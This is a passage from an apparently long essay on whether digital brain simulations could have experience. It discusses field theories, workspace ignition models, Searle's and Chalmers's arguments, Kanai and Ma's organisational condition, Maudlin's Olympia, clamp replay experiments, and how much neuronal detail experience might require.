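Ions flowing through neurons create a weak electromagnetic field in and around the brain. Some theorists, including the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden, think experience is this field, or part of it, rather than the firing of the neurons that produce it.

A program can calculate such a field by dividing the tissue into small blocks, adding up the effects of all the simulated currents, and storing a number for the field strength in each block. It can also calculate how the field affects the neurons and adjust their spikes accordingly. But these calculations don't create a field of that strength and shape in the computer.

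Suppose the program stores a field strength of 1 volt per metre in the standard 64-bit floating-point format, and the value then doubles to 2. Eleven of the 64 bits change, and the number of bits set to 1 falls from ten to one. The field around the memory chip does not double. Neighbouring blocks of simulated tissue may also have their numbers stored far apart, or on different machines. The shape of the computer's own electromagnetic field depends on the layout of the circuits and on how the chip encodes numbers. Running the same program on a different chip would therefore change the physical field without changing the simulated one.

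If a field theory is true, a digital simulation could predict every spike correctly and still lack the field that makes up experience. Adding detail or using a faster computer would not change this, although building a machine that generates a brain-like field might. Integrated information theory also makes experience depend on the physical machine, but for a different reason.

Workspace theory has no such barrier. A workspace theorist who is also a computational functionalist would say that if a program passes information around in the right way, the information really is globally available within it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort these disagreements by how detailed a description of a system must be to settle whether the system is conscious. It treats claims about physical material separately, as limits on what can realise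 the organisation at each level of description.

### The small-model problem

The success of the ignition models creates a difficulty for workspace theory, because ignition turned out to be easy to produce. With a time step of 0.1 ms, the network of 960 neurons would need fewer than ten million neuron updates for each simulated second, which is little work for a laptop. Ignition can also be simulated without modelling individual neurons. In *The cortical ignition is related to local and mesoscale features*, Castro and Orio (2020) studied how readily brain regions ignite, using mean-field models with wiring taken from macaques, mice, rats and fruit flies.

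Few people would call any of these programs conscious. Someone could argue that the small network has some very slight experience, but the models provide no evidence for that beyond the theory itself. If none of these programs is conscious, then ignition is either not sufficient for experience or sufficient only under further conditions that the theory would have to state.

Klatzmann and colleagues make the first option easy to accept, because they claim only to explain conscious access. They sensibly add that if workspace theory is wrong and ignition is not a sign of conscious access, their model will still offer an explanation of the recorded activity. A successful simulation of ignition therefore supports an account of how ignition happens, but it doesn't show whether ignition has anything to do with experience.

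Experience might also require a larger workspace, with millions of neurons or many more than two possible contents. But Dehaene and Changeux built a minimal network to look for properties that might not depend on the number of neurons. If size matters for experience but not for ignition, the theory needs a reason other than ignition for setting a minimum size.

A better answer is that the small network isn't really a workspace. In the theory, ignition matters because it makes information available to many specialised processors. The 2005 network has no processors for language, memory or planning to use that information. Its two "representations" are two sets of columns, and nothing makes either set represent a face rather than a house. Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge that each area is very minimal and that a more complete model would broadcast the stimulus to many other areas.

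This answer rules out the 960-neuron network as a counterexample, but it works less well for later models. Klatzmann and colleagues say their model has the major characteristics of a global workspace, including sensory modules that compete to pass on information and a wide set of areas that broadcast it. Yet its stimulus is a current injected into one population, and no area uses the result. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* describes a spiking network that goes further, showing ignition while it learns trace conditioning, a task in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap in time. Modellers could keep adding simple processors to such a network, and defenders of the theory would then need to say how many are enough and what they must be able to do.

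Changeux himself now asks for much more than ignition. Farisco, Evers and Changeux treat the human brain as a benchmark for artificial consciousness, and their list of relevant features also includes spontaneous activity, a rich mixture of cell types and chemicals, a body, emotions and rewards, a long period of development, and social life. They think present AI systems may come close to conscious access by broadcasting information between modules, but appear unable to have subjective experience. Their conclusion about subjective experience would apply at least as strongly to the small ignition models.

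They also describe several levels of consciousness. The lowest, which they attribute to rats and mice, involves moving spontaneously, storing representations in long-term memory, and using them to approach some things and avoid others. The 2005 network has spontaneous activity, but it cannot learn and has nothing to approach or avoid. Eon's virtual fly has a simulated body, but it cannot learn either.

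The list gives reasons to doubt that a small program has experiences, even for someone who takes ignition seriously. But it doesn't provide a criterion for deciding which systems are conscious. Farisco and colleagues avoid claiming that these features are necessary, because evidence that they accompany consciousness in humans cannot show that every conscious system needs them. They therefore advise researchers to state which kind and level of consciousness they mean, and for now to avoid using the same word for humans and machines. Researchers following this advice would describe the macaque model as reproducing a proposed mechanism of conscious access in a detection task.

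Experiments on people may narrow the options. Klatzmann and colleagues say that workspace theory would be wrong if researchers found either conscious access or ignition without the other. People can say whether they saw a stimulus, so researchers can compare their reports with their recorded brain activity. The simulations cannot provide such a counterexample, because the modellers chose to count sustained prefrontal activity as detection.

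## Does being a simulation rule out experience?

Some philosophers think that no simulated brain could have experiences, however accurate the simulation. The best-known argument comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them soaked, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to think or feel.

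### The storm analogy

If Searle is right, making a brain simulation more detailed would not bring it closer to having experience, just as a weather model that followed every raindrop would not make the computer wet. Giving CerebroSim branched cells, learning synapses and a complete human connectome would then produce only a more accurate description of a brain.

Searle treated brains like storms because he thought that brains produce experience through their particular biology, much as glands produce milk. Two machines can run the same program on different hardware and have few physical powers in common. In a later version of the argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he objected that specifying a program "leaves out the biologically specific powers of the brain". He thought that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain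 could also be conscious, but that running the right program would not be enough to give it those powers.

Another argument for the objection is that what a program represents depends on its users. The number −65 in a computer's memory stands for a voltage only because people use it that way. Below threshold, the equation for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron also describes the temperature of a heated room, with the outdoor temperature in place of the resting voltage and the heater in place of the input current. The same calculation could simulate a neuron or a room, depending on what its users intended. A person's pain doesn't depend on how anyone else describes it, so it would be odd if a computer's pain did.

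Searle also imagined a man operating valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The water copies the brain's pattern of firing, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. This example is less convincing. Maudlin, himself a critic of computational theories, objects in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) that any mental states might belong to a second mind, separate from the man's. If the man were running the program for a toothache, nobody would expect his own tooth to hurt. Maudlin also gives no weight to the feeling that pipes are the wrong sort of thing to be conscious, because it is just as hard to understand how signals in neurons produce a toothache.

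### What a simulation can reproduce

Functionalists reply that simulations do reproduce some things. A laptop simulating a pocket calculator, for example, really multiplies 7 by 8. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it depends only on a system's pattern of causal organisation, whatever the parts are made of. Digestion is not an organisational invariant, because a device could copy the pattern of interactions in a stomach without breaking down any food. Chalmers argues that the mind is one, so a computer with the right causal organisation would have a mind.

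The storm and calculator analogies cannot settle whether experience resembles wetness or arithmetic. Anyone can touch a computer to find out whether it is wet, or check its multiplication, but nobody has a comparable test for experience. People probably favor the analogy that fits what they already think experience is like.

The calculator comparison has a weakness, because even which simple logical operation a device performs can depend on what its user takes the voltages to mean. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes a device with two inputs that puts out 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The device calculates AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts means "true".

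The philosopher Hilary Putnam took this kind of problem further. A rock passes through a long series of slightly different physical states as its atoms move. Someone could pair each state with a step in a run of any program and say that the rock had carried out the program. If that were enough for experience, rocks would have every experience that a computer could have.

The usual reply is that a computation includes counterfactuals, or facts about what the system would have done with other inputs. A multiplying machine must be able to give the right answer for 4 × 6 even if someone only enters 3 × 3. This requirement makes it much harder to find a computer in a rock, although Campero and colleagues note that Putnam argued a sufficiently contrived pairing could imitate the counterfactuals too.

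### Four ways to resemble a brain

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to specify what a simulation would need to share a brain's experiences, if experience depends on computation. They distinguish four relations that people can confuse when they use the word "simulation".

- **External simulation** requires only that an observer interpret the states of one system as representing those of another. A weather model simulates a storm in this sense, and every brain model described so far simulates nervous tissue.
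- **Implementation** requires the machine's physical states to change in step with the states of a computation. This must hold for all relevant inputs and disturbances, so a match that someone finds afterwards in a single run doesn't count.
- **Realisation** adds that the states must be the system's own. Each one must make a physical difference to what the system does next and how it responds to a disturbance.
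- **Duplication** requires the same relevant physical make-up as well. A duplicate of a brain would need biological tissue, or at least the same physical structure down to some level of detail.

An observer might invent a code that groups a machine's physical states so that the groups follow the steps of some computation. If the code keeps working for other inputs, the machine implements the computation. But the groups may exist only in the code and have no physical effects of their own, in which case the machine implements the computation without realising it.

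Kanai and Ma think experience depends on realisation. They consider external simulation too weak a criterion, and duplication stricter than a computational theory needs. A machine can simulate a brain from its users' point of view and also realise the brain's organisation, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it does both.

### The condition for shared organisation

Suppose B is a brain and M is a machine. Kanai and Ma require a one-to-one translation, h, between the states of B and the states of M, with similar translations for their inputs, for the interventions an experimenter could make, and for the measurements the experimenter could take. The states must change in matching ways:

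$$h\big(\Delta_B^{a,\omega}(s)\big) = \Delta_M^{h(a),\,h(\omega)}\big(h(s)\big)$$

Here, s is a state of the brain, a is an intervention, ω is the input, and Δ gives the next state. Letting the brain take one step and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the starting state and then letting the machine take the step.

A second requirement is that, after any relevant intervention, every measurement on the machine, including those of internal parts, must match the corresponding measurement on the brain. The machine must also physically go through the states, so storing a connectome without running it is not enough. If experience depends on the body or its surroundings, the machine needs counterparts of those too.

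Kanai and Ma show how this works with a system that has two internal variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it also receives an input, u, of 0 or 1. Its rule is

$$x_{\text{next}} = y, \qquad y_{\text{next}} = x \oplus u$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The output is x. The table shows the system starting from x = 0 and y = 0, with the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The last column shows what happens if an experimenter sets y to 1 at time 2.

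| Time | Input | x, y in the normal run | x, y with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 5 | – | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The intervention changes the output at times 3 and 5. A machine that shares this system's organisation must respond to the same intervention in the same way.

A register machine can do this with one physical memory cell for x and another for y, updating both by the rule at each step. An experimenter who sets the second cell to 1 at time 2 gets the last column of the table. The cells' material, silicon or otherwise, does not matter.

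A lookup table stores the correct output for every possible series of inputs. Covering times 0 to 5 takes 63 entries, and covering the output after a hundred inputs would take more than 10³⁰. From outside, nobody could tell the table from the register machine. But no part of the table plays the role of y, so an experimenter has nothing to set to 1 at time 2. Changing a stored output would not alter later outputs the way changing y does. Kanai and Ma would accept a table that contained physical variables with the right effects on each other, but such a system would do much more than look up stored outputs.

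A recording does not reproduce even the system's outward behaviour, because it stores only the outputs of one run, in this case 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. If the first input had been 0 instead of 1, the correct outputs would have been 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, but the recording would still play the original series.

Kanai and Ma also discuss an "unfolded" machine with separate parts for each time step, which raises the question of how much the hardware matters to experience.

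This condition matters for real brain models. In a typical simulation of point neurons, the computer stores each neuron's voltage, and changing the stored number changes later spikes, much as changing y does. The memory-saving version of the cortical microcircuit does not store its synapses, so an experimenter could not weaken one without changing the program. If individual synapses are part of the organisation that matters, this version could fail the condition even if it produced exactly the same spikes as a version that stores them. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary digital computer can satisfy the condition.

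### What the theorem proves

Kanai and Ma derive a theorem from this definition. If a property such as feeling pain depends only on a system's organisation in this sense, then a machine that has the same organisation as a brain that feels pain also feels pain.

Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the theorem follows almost immediately from its definitions. It is like saying that if a triangle's area depends only on the lengths of its sides, then two triangles with the same side lengths have the same area. The mathematics gives no reason to believe that experience depends only on organisation. They do not claim that it does, or that any existing computer has the right organisation.

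The theorem also covers only systems that change in discrete steps, have a finite number of states and involve no randomness. A brain fits none of these conditions neatly, although Kanai and Ma offer an approximate version for systems that differ slightly. They don't say at which level of detail to compare the machine with the brain. A system may have several sets of states of its own, such as the voltages of single cells and the average activity of whole populations, and the machine might match the brain at one level but not at another.

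Kanai and Ma conclude that a critic who denies that a simulated brain has experience must say what structure it lacks and why experience needs that structure. This is a fair demand on anyone who relies on the word "simulation" alone. It has less force against Searle, who points to the brain's biology, even if he can't say which part of it matters. Kanai and Ma haven't identified the organisation that experience depends on either, so it isn't obvious that the sceptic should carry the whole burden of proof.

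### Replaying a five-neuron brain

Both the condition and the usual answer to Putnam make experience depend partly on what a system would have done in other circumstances. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) uses a small simulation to show why this is puzzling. Aru and Larkum also helped develop the theory that places the key mechanism of consciousness in dendrites.

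The artificial subject has a light sensor, two input nodes and a "visual cortex" of five Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, named a to e. The neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it. Green light switches on both input nodes, which drive neurons a and b, and the spikes from these two make the other three fire. Red light switches on only the node for b, and blue light only the node for a. In either case only one neuron fires, which is not enough to make the others fire.

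Gidon and colleagues showed the subject a green light and recorded the voltage of every neuron at every time step. They then played the recording back into the same neurons through a simulated voltage clamp. A voltage clamp is a laboratory device that measures a cell's voltage and injects whatever current is needed to bring it to a target, which here was the recorded voltage.

| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
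|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | b | None |
| None | On | All five | Replaces the input to a and b |
| Red | On | All five | Replaces the missing input to a |
| Green | On | All five | None |

With green light and the clamp on, the neurons already follow the recording, so the clamp corrects nothing and each neuron responds to its neighbours as it would without the clamp. But if the light had been red, the clamp would still have forced all five neurons to fire. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it leaves the network unable to respond differently to different colours.

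Gidon and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that distinguishing colours in this way gives the subject an experience of colour. They do not claim that five neurons are conscious, and readers can substitute any larger network and any computation they prefer. On a computational theory, a system that would produce the same sequence whatever colour it was shown no longer performs the original computation. Switching on the clamp should therefore change the subject's experience, or even end it. Yet under green light the clamp injects no current and changes no spike, and Gidon and colleagues find it hard to believe that it could alter an experience under those conditions.

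They also consider a subject who wears glasses that turn all light green. The subject could never see red through them, but the cortex could still respond to red. On a computational theory, the clamp would therefore threaten the subject's experience and the glasses would not, although brain activity under green light is the same with either.

The simulation illustrates the argument but does not test it, because the result follows from how a clamp works and nobody measured any experience. The clamp does nothing only within the simulated world. The computer still compares the voltages at every step and calculates a current of zero, so it does slightly more work when the clamp is on. In living tissue, random noise would keep pushing the voltages away from the recording. Gidon and colleagues say that a real clamp would cancel this noise and put back the recorded noise, so it would inject current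 all the time. A philosopher could avoid these complications by imagining a device that truly does nothing.

### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin had described such a device in 1989. He began with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly produces an experience, such as a toothache. Klara stores information in a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step it checks a trough, may fill or empty it, and moves to another.

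He then designed a much simpler machine, Olympia, to reproduce one of Klara's runs. He rearranged the troughs in the order that Klara visits them. An arm travels along the row and fills or empties each trough exactly as Klara did. The arm on its own is a kind of recording, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs held. A computational theory should therefore imply that it feels nothing.

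Maudlin next attached a copy of Klara to each trough and jammed the copy's gears with a piece of wood. If a trough held something different from what it held in the original run, a float would move, pull out the wood and let that copy of Klara take over. Olympia now responds correctly to every possible input and therefore runs the program. But when the troughs hold what they held originally, no float moves, every copy of Klara stays still, and the arm makes exactly the same movements as before.

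A computational theory seems to imply that Olympia has a toothache only when the motionless machinery is attached. Maudlin thinks that experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time, and this activity is the same whether or not the machinery is attached. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for experience.

He makes the conclusion look even stranger by hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each Klara. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the wood came out. Olympia can no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so her toothache should disappear. In another version, the chains that connect the floats to the wood slowly rust. When they become too weak to pull the wood out, the toothache should end, although nothing else about the run has changed.

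Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument doesn't rely on Putnam's claim about rocks. Maudlin accepts that a real computation needs the right counterfactuals, but asks how they could matter to an experience when the parts responsible for them are idle.

Like Maudlin's strips of metal, the clamp removes a system's other possible responses without affecting the actual run. According to *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016), Klein objected that Maudlin's machine, Olympia, is a special case of an "oracle machine", a computer that can consult ready-made answers. Olympia depends on the results of a computation that Klara has already done, so it may be the wrong kind of machine for testing a theory of consciousness. This objection is much weaker against the clamped five-neuron network, because under green light its neurons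 still make one another fire and the recording only serves as a check.

### Does Kanai and Ma's reply work for the clamp?

Kanai and Ma answer Maudlin by counting the parts that give a machine its other possible responses only if those parts are "load-bearing", meaning that they help produce what the machine is actually doing. The register machine passes because it reads and writes the cell for y at every step, and that same cell determines what would happen if someone changed y. Olympia's copies of Klara do nothing during the run, so they are not part of her organisation. On this view Olympia never has a toothache, with or without the strips of metal.

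That answers Maudlin's example well, but its implications for the clamp are less clear. Kanai and Ma could leave the clamp out of the system because removing it would not change the activity under green light. The network would then keep its organisation and any experience that went with it, and the paradox would disappear. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box.

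But their condition also requires the right responses to interventions. If an experimenter nudged the voltage of neuron b while the clamp was on, the clamp would immediately restore it. To say that the network keeps its organisation, Kanai and Ma would have to consider how it would respond if someone removed the clamp first. Their rule about load-bearing parts doesn't require this, because it excludes idle parts that add possible responses, and the clamp is an idle part that removes them.

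They could instead count the clamp as part of the system, since it measures every voltage all the time. Gidon and colleagues argue that the clamp becomes part of the computation's rules because it makes some states unreachable. Ma and Kanai's earlier paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), suggests the same view, since it rejects replayed recordings on the grounds that intervening on them does not have the effects it would have in the original system. But then switching on the clamp under green light would destroy the network's organisation, and a device that injected no current could end an experience after all.

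The rule also has to account for silent neurons. Under red light, only b fires in the five-neuron network. Twelve of the network's fifteen connections start from other neurons, so they carry no signals, and cutting them would not change the activity. If those connections are idle in the same sense as Klara's copies, the network loses most of its organisation whenever the light is red. In the cortical microcircuit, where neurons fire about three times a second, most connections would be idle at any given moment.

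If the silent connections do count, Maudlin's puzzle also applies to living brains. He imagines two recordings of a person's brain in which the same neurons fire at the same times. Between the recordings, someone cuts a synapse that played no part in the activity. A computational theory would then imply that the person's experience might have changed, or even that the person might have been conscious only during the first recording.

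### Ways out of the puzzle

A computational functionalist could accept that unused possibilities matter to experience, which is also part of integrated information theory, though for different reasons. The evidence from real brains doesn't rule this out. Campero and colleagues repeat Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, which suggests that experience depends on actual events. But an anaesthetic changes both what the brain does and what it could do, so we can't tell from its effects which of the two matters.

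Many people will still side with Maudlin. Gidon and colleagues compare their clamp to a device in a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones plans to do something immoral, unaware that a device in his brain will force him to do it if he changes his mind. He goes ahead on his own, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible, although he could not have done anything else. If unused possibilities don't affect Jones's responsibility, it is natural to think they don't affect his experience while he acts. The two cases may differ, though, because responsibility is a moral judgement and experience is not.

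Another response is to treat a computation as something that actually happens. *Conscious Computations*, a reply to Maudlin, argues that he confused an algorithm, or method of calculation, with the actual computations. If a computation is the actual change from input to output, Klara's motionless copies have no part in it. But this response gives up the counterfactuals that ruled out recordings and rocks.

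A more promising approach is to require the right pattern of actual causes. In the clamped network under green light, current from neurons a and b actually makes the others fire, so the pattern is intact. Gidon and colleagues also describe a cruder kind of replay that ignores the neurons' inputs and overwrites their voltages. It produces the same spikes but, like a recording, lacks the causal links between the neurons. On this view, the clamped network could keep its experience, but the overwritten network and the recording would have none.

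Whether a theory based on actual causes avoids counterfactuals depends on what counts as a cause. On one account, neuron a's spike caused neuron c's only if c would not have fired without it. With the clamp on, c would have fired anyway, so a would not be a cause. This seems wrong, because a gunman who kills someone has caused the death even if a second gunman was ready to shoot. Gidon and colleagues instead identify causes by the physical process that connects one event to the next. Maudlin also prefers a theory based on actual causes, although he thinks certain counterfactuals may still have to be true of a conscious system, provided they depend on its actual activity. Such a theory would still be a form of functionalism, but running the right program would no longer be enough for experience.

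Gidon and colleagues go further and suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", which come from the physical make-up of a living brain. They think people are more likely to see consciousness in machines that lack it than to miss it in machines that have it. The clamp experiment gives little support for this contrast between brains and machines, because by their own account, clamping five living neurons in a dish would erase the network's alternatives in the same way. The puzzle about the role of unused possibilities therefore arises for both biological and simulated neurons.

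Maudlin thinks Olympia shows that running a program is not enough for experience, but he allows that a brain made of silicon chips or water pipes might be conscious if its parts affected one another in the right way. A simulated brain on an ordinary computer might not meet that condition, because its neurons affect one another only through the processor and memory that run the program.

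## How much biological detail would experience require?

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers went further than Maudlin and argued that a brain made of silicon chips would be conscious if the chips did everything relevant that neurons do. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers imagines replacing one of his neurons with a chip. Small devices convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates how the neuron would have responded, and other devices convert the result back into signals for the neighbouring cells. A second chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips exchange digital signals directly. This continues until chips have replaced every neuron, and the glia too if they turn out to matter.

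Every brain in the series has the same organisation, so they all produce the same behaviour. Suppose the last brain, which is all silicon, has no experience. Then experience must have either vanished suddenly at some step or faded gradually.

If experience vanished suddenly as chips replaced a brain's neurons one by one, replacing a single neuron would end a rich experience. Someone could then switch the experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

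If experience faded as silicon replaced neurons, Joe, a man whose brain is half silicon, would be wrong about almost everything he feels, despite being rational and attentive. At a basketball game, he would say that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow while seeing only a faint pink. He would complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only the mildest twinge. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see, but those patients' reasoning is impaired.

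The dancing qualia case addresses people who accept that the silicon brain has experiences but think they might differ from the original's, with blue in place of red. Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. He then installs that stage's chips as a backup beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between the two. Each flip would change the colour the person sees, but the person would never notice, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

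Both cases support the view that the mind depends only on causal organisation. Chalmers presents this as the most plausible view but does not claim to have proved it.

Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as the chips go in and listens helplessly as his own voice says that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the thought "I'm going blind" would need some change in the brain's activity, and there isn't one. The philosopher Ned Block has a better objection, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth also makes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, the replacement would change the patient's experience, but a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. This objection makes Joe's mistakes less absurd, but it is less convincing in the dancing case, where the person stares at a colour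 while someone flips the switch.

### What the replacements must do

The argument works only if each chip does everything the neuron it replaced did for the rest of the brain. Chalmers says that if silicon cannot duplicate a neuron's function, his principle doesn't apply to silicon brains. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is even compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the right organisation.

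The simulated neurons in today's large models fall well short of this premise. If the chips ran leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses, they would ignore where on a cell's branches each input arrived, so they would often fire at the wrong time. They would not learn or release neuromodulators. After enough replacements, the patient would probably speak and remember differently, or not at all.

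A sceptic can then say, without absurdity, that experience faded and behaviour changed along with it. Chalmers himself notes that both happen when people fall asleep. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a brain of simplified neurons would keep its experiences, or that it would lose them.

The premise doesn't require a chip to match a neuron exactly. Real synapses are partly random, so a living neuron would not respond to the same input in exactly the same way twice. A chip should be good enough if its responses differ from the neuron's by no more than the neuron's own responses to the same input vary.

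Chalmers also extends the argument to a case that resembles an ordinary computer. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons one by one, then taking over each other's jobs, until a single worker updates the written record of each neuron's state in turn. A processor core does something similar with numbers in memory. Chalmers thinks the experience would survive if the causal organisation did, even among marks on paper. Whether a computer preserves that organisation depends partly on its hardware.

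### How much does one neuron compute?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how hard it is to imitate a cortical neuron. They used a detailed compartment model to simulate a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, sent random spikes to synapses all over its branches, and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple adding units, to predict from the same input whether the simulated cell would fire in each millisecond.

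The score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond in which the cell fired higher than a random one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

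The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that a network needs five to eight layers to imitate the complete cell. Most of the difficulty comes from NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the voltage around them is already high. The effect of an input therefore depends on which of its neighbours are active. Imitating a single branch with nine synapses took four units, one of which responded best when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

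The size of Beniaguev's network shows only what is enough to imitate the cell, because a different design might do the same job with less. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that imitates the same cell with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million in Beniaguev's network. The main difference is that the newer design's artificial neuron has a memory, made up of about 20 values that fade at different speeds. It is therefore misleading to summarize the earlier result as "one neuron equals a seven-layer network".

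Spieler and colleagues also fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data, and it scored only 0.912. A cell that fires once a second has 999 silent milliseconds for each one with a spike. A model that scores 0.991 rates about 9 of the silent ones higher than the typical spike, and a model that scores 0.912 rates about 88 of them higher. Removing the reset after each spike raised the score only to 0.926, so the neuron probably scored poorly because it reduces all its inputs to one running total.

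Adjusting a point neuron's parameters cannot make up for its lack of dendrites. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes human neurons whose upper dendrites produce a local spike in response to either of two inputs, but not to both together. In a point neuron, if each of two excitatory inputs is enough to cross the threshold, the two together will too.

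Human neurons may be especially hard to replace. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* compares models of human and rat cells by training a standard network on each and measuring how badly it does. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page on which the researchers released their trained networks, gives the formula for this "functional complexity index":

$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-0.9)\big)}$$

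AUC is the same prediction score as before. A cell has an index of 0 if the network predicts it with an AUC of 0.999, 0.5 if the AUC is 0.99, and 1 if it is 0.9. Human cells were significantly more complex than rat cells on this index, mainly because of their NMDA receptors and their dendrites' larger surface area and different branching pattern.

All these studies imitate simulated cells, so they would miss anything the compartment models leave out. For example, the simulated cell in Beniaguev's study had synapses of fixed strength, so a network that imitated it perfectly would still not learn as a living neuron does.

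The results also separate accurate firing from accurate internal structure. A chip running Spieler's artificial neuron could come much closer to Chalmers's premise than a point neuron, because it fires at nearly the right times. But it has no dendrites, so it contains nothing that corresponds to the channels an experimenter might block on one branch. Someone who thinks whole neurons are the smallest parts that matter would not see this as a loss. Aru, Suzuki and Larkum, however, locate the key mechanism of consciousness in the dendrites. On their view, the chip might imitate a conscious brain's neurons while omitting the process that made the brain conscious.

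### How close is close enough?

No simulation will match a brain exactly. Besides their theorem about systems with identical organisation, Kanai and Ma therefore give an approximate version. Let d_K be the difference in causal organisation between brain B and machine M, and let d_Q be the difference in their experience. They assume that experience varies smoothly with organisation, in the sense that some fixed number L satisfies

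$$d_Q(B, M) \le L \times d_K(B, M)$$

for all the systems in question. If the difference in organisation is smaller than ε, the difference in experience must then be smaller than L × ε.

Suppose, for illustration, that differences in organisation range from 0 to 1, and that researchers measure differences in experience in steps, each the smallest difference a person could notice. The table gives the largest possible difference in experience.

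| | Organisation within 0.02 | Organisation within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 10 | 0.2 steps | 2 steps |
| L = 100 | 2 steps | 20 steps |
| L = 1,000 | 20 steps | 200 steps |

If L is 10, a model within 0.02 of the brain has experiences indistinguishable from the brain's. If L is 1,000, the same model's experiences could differ from the brain's by 20 noticeable steps, though the difference could be much smaller because the result sets only an upper limit.

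Nobody knows L. To estimate it, researchers would need many pairs of systems in which they could measure both organisation and experience. Researchers can ask people what they experience as a drug or an injury changes their brains, which might show how steeply experience varies with organisation among human brains. They cannot use this method on a simulation without first deciding whether to believe its reports.

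Nobody knows how to measure d_K either. Kanai and Ma list several candidates, including differences in how systems change over time, respond to interventions and pass on information. The choice matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a network that lost nine-tenths of its synapses, the 1/√K rule kept the firing rates roughly right but cut the feedback by more than two-thirds. The reduced network is therefore almost identical to the original by a measure based on firing rates, but far from it by one based on feedback.

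The smoothness assumption could also be false. Experience might disappear at a single point in a long series of brains, each slightly simpler than the one before. If the two brains on either side of that point differ by 0.0002 in organisation and 100 steps in experience, L must be at least 500,000. If the series is finer, so that they differ by only 0.0001 in organisation, L must be at least a million. No fixed value of L is large enough for every such series.

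Chalmers's argument against sudden disappearance gives some reason to expect that experience changes without jumps, but such a change can still be very steep. In the models of ignition described earlier, a tiny difference in the network's state can determine whether activity spreads or dies away. A workspace theorist might therefore expect L to be very large for brains close to that threshold. Kanai and Ma accept that if tiny physical differences can greatly alter experience, the measure of organisation has to include them. Until someone settles these points, a modeller cannot use their result to judge whether an error of 0.02 is acceptable.

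### The case for detail below the spikes

Some researchers think experience requires the processes that keep cells alive. Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not claim that consciousness requires carbon, so a machine might be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense.

Part of Seth's case is that a brain's activity is hard to separate from its upkeep. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron by preventing a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, so the timing of a neuron's spikes may depend partly on its own chemistry. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Computer designers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but Seth sees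 no such division in the brain, where activity continually changes the tissue that produces it.

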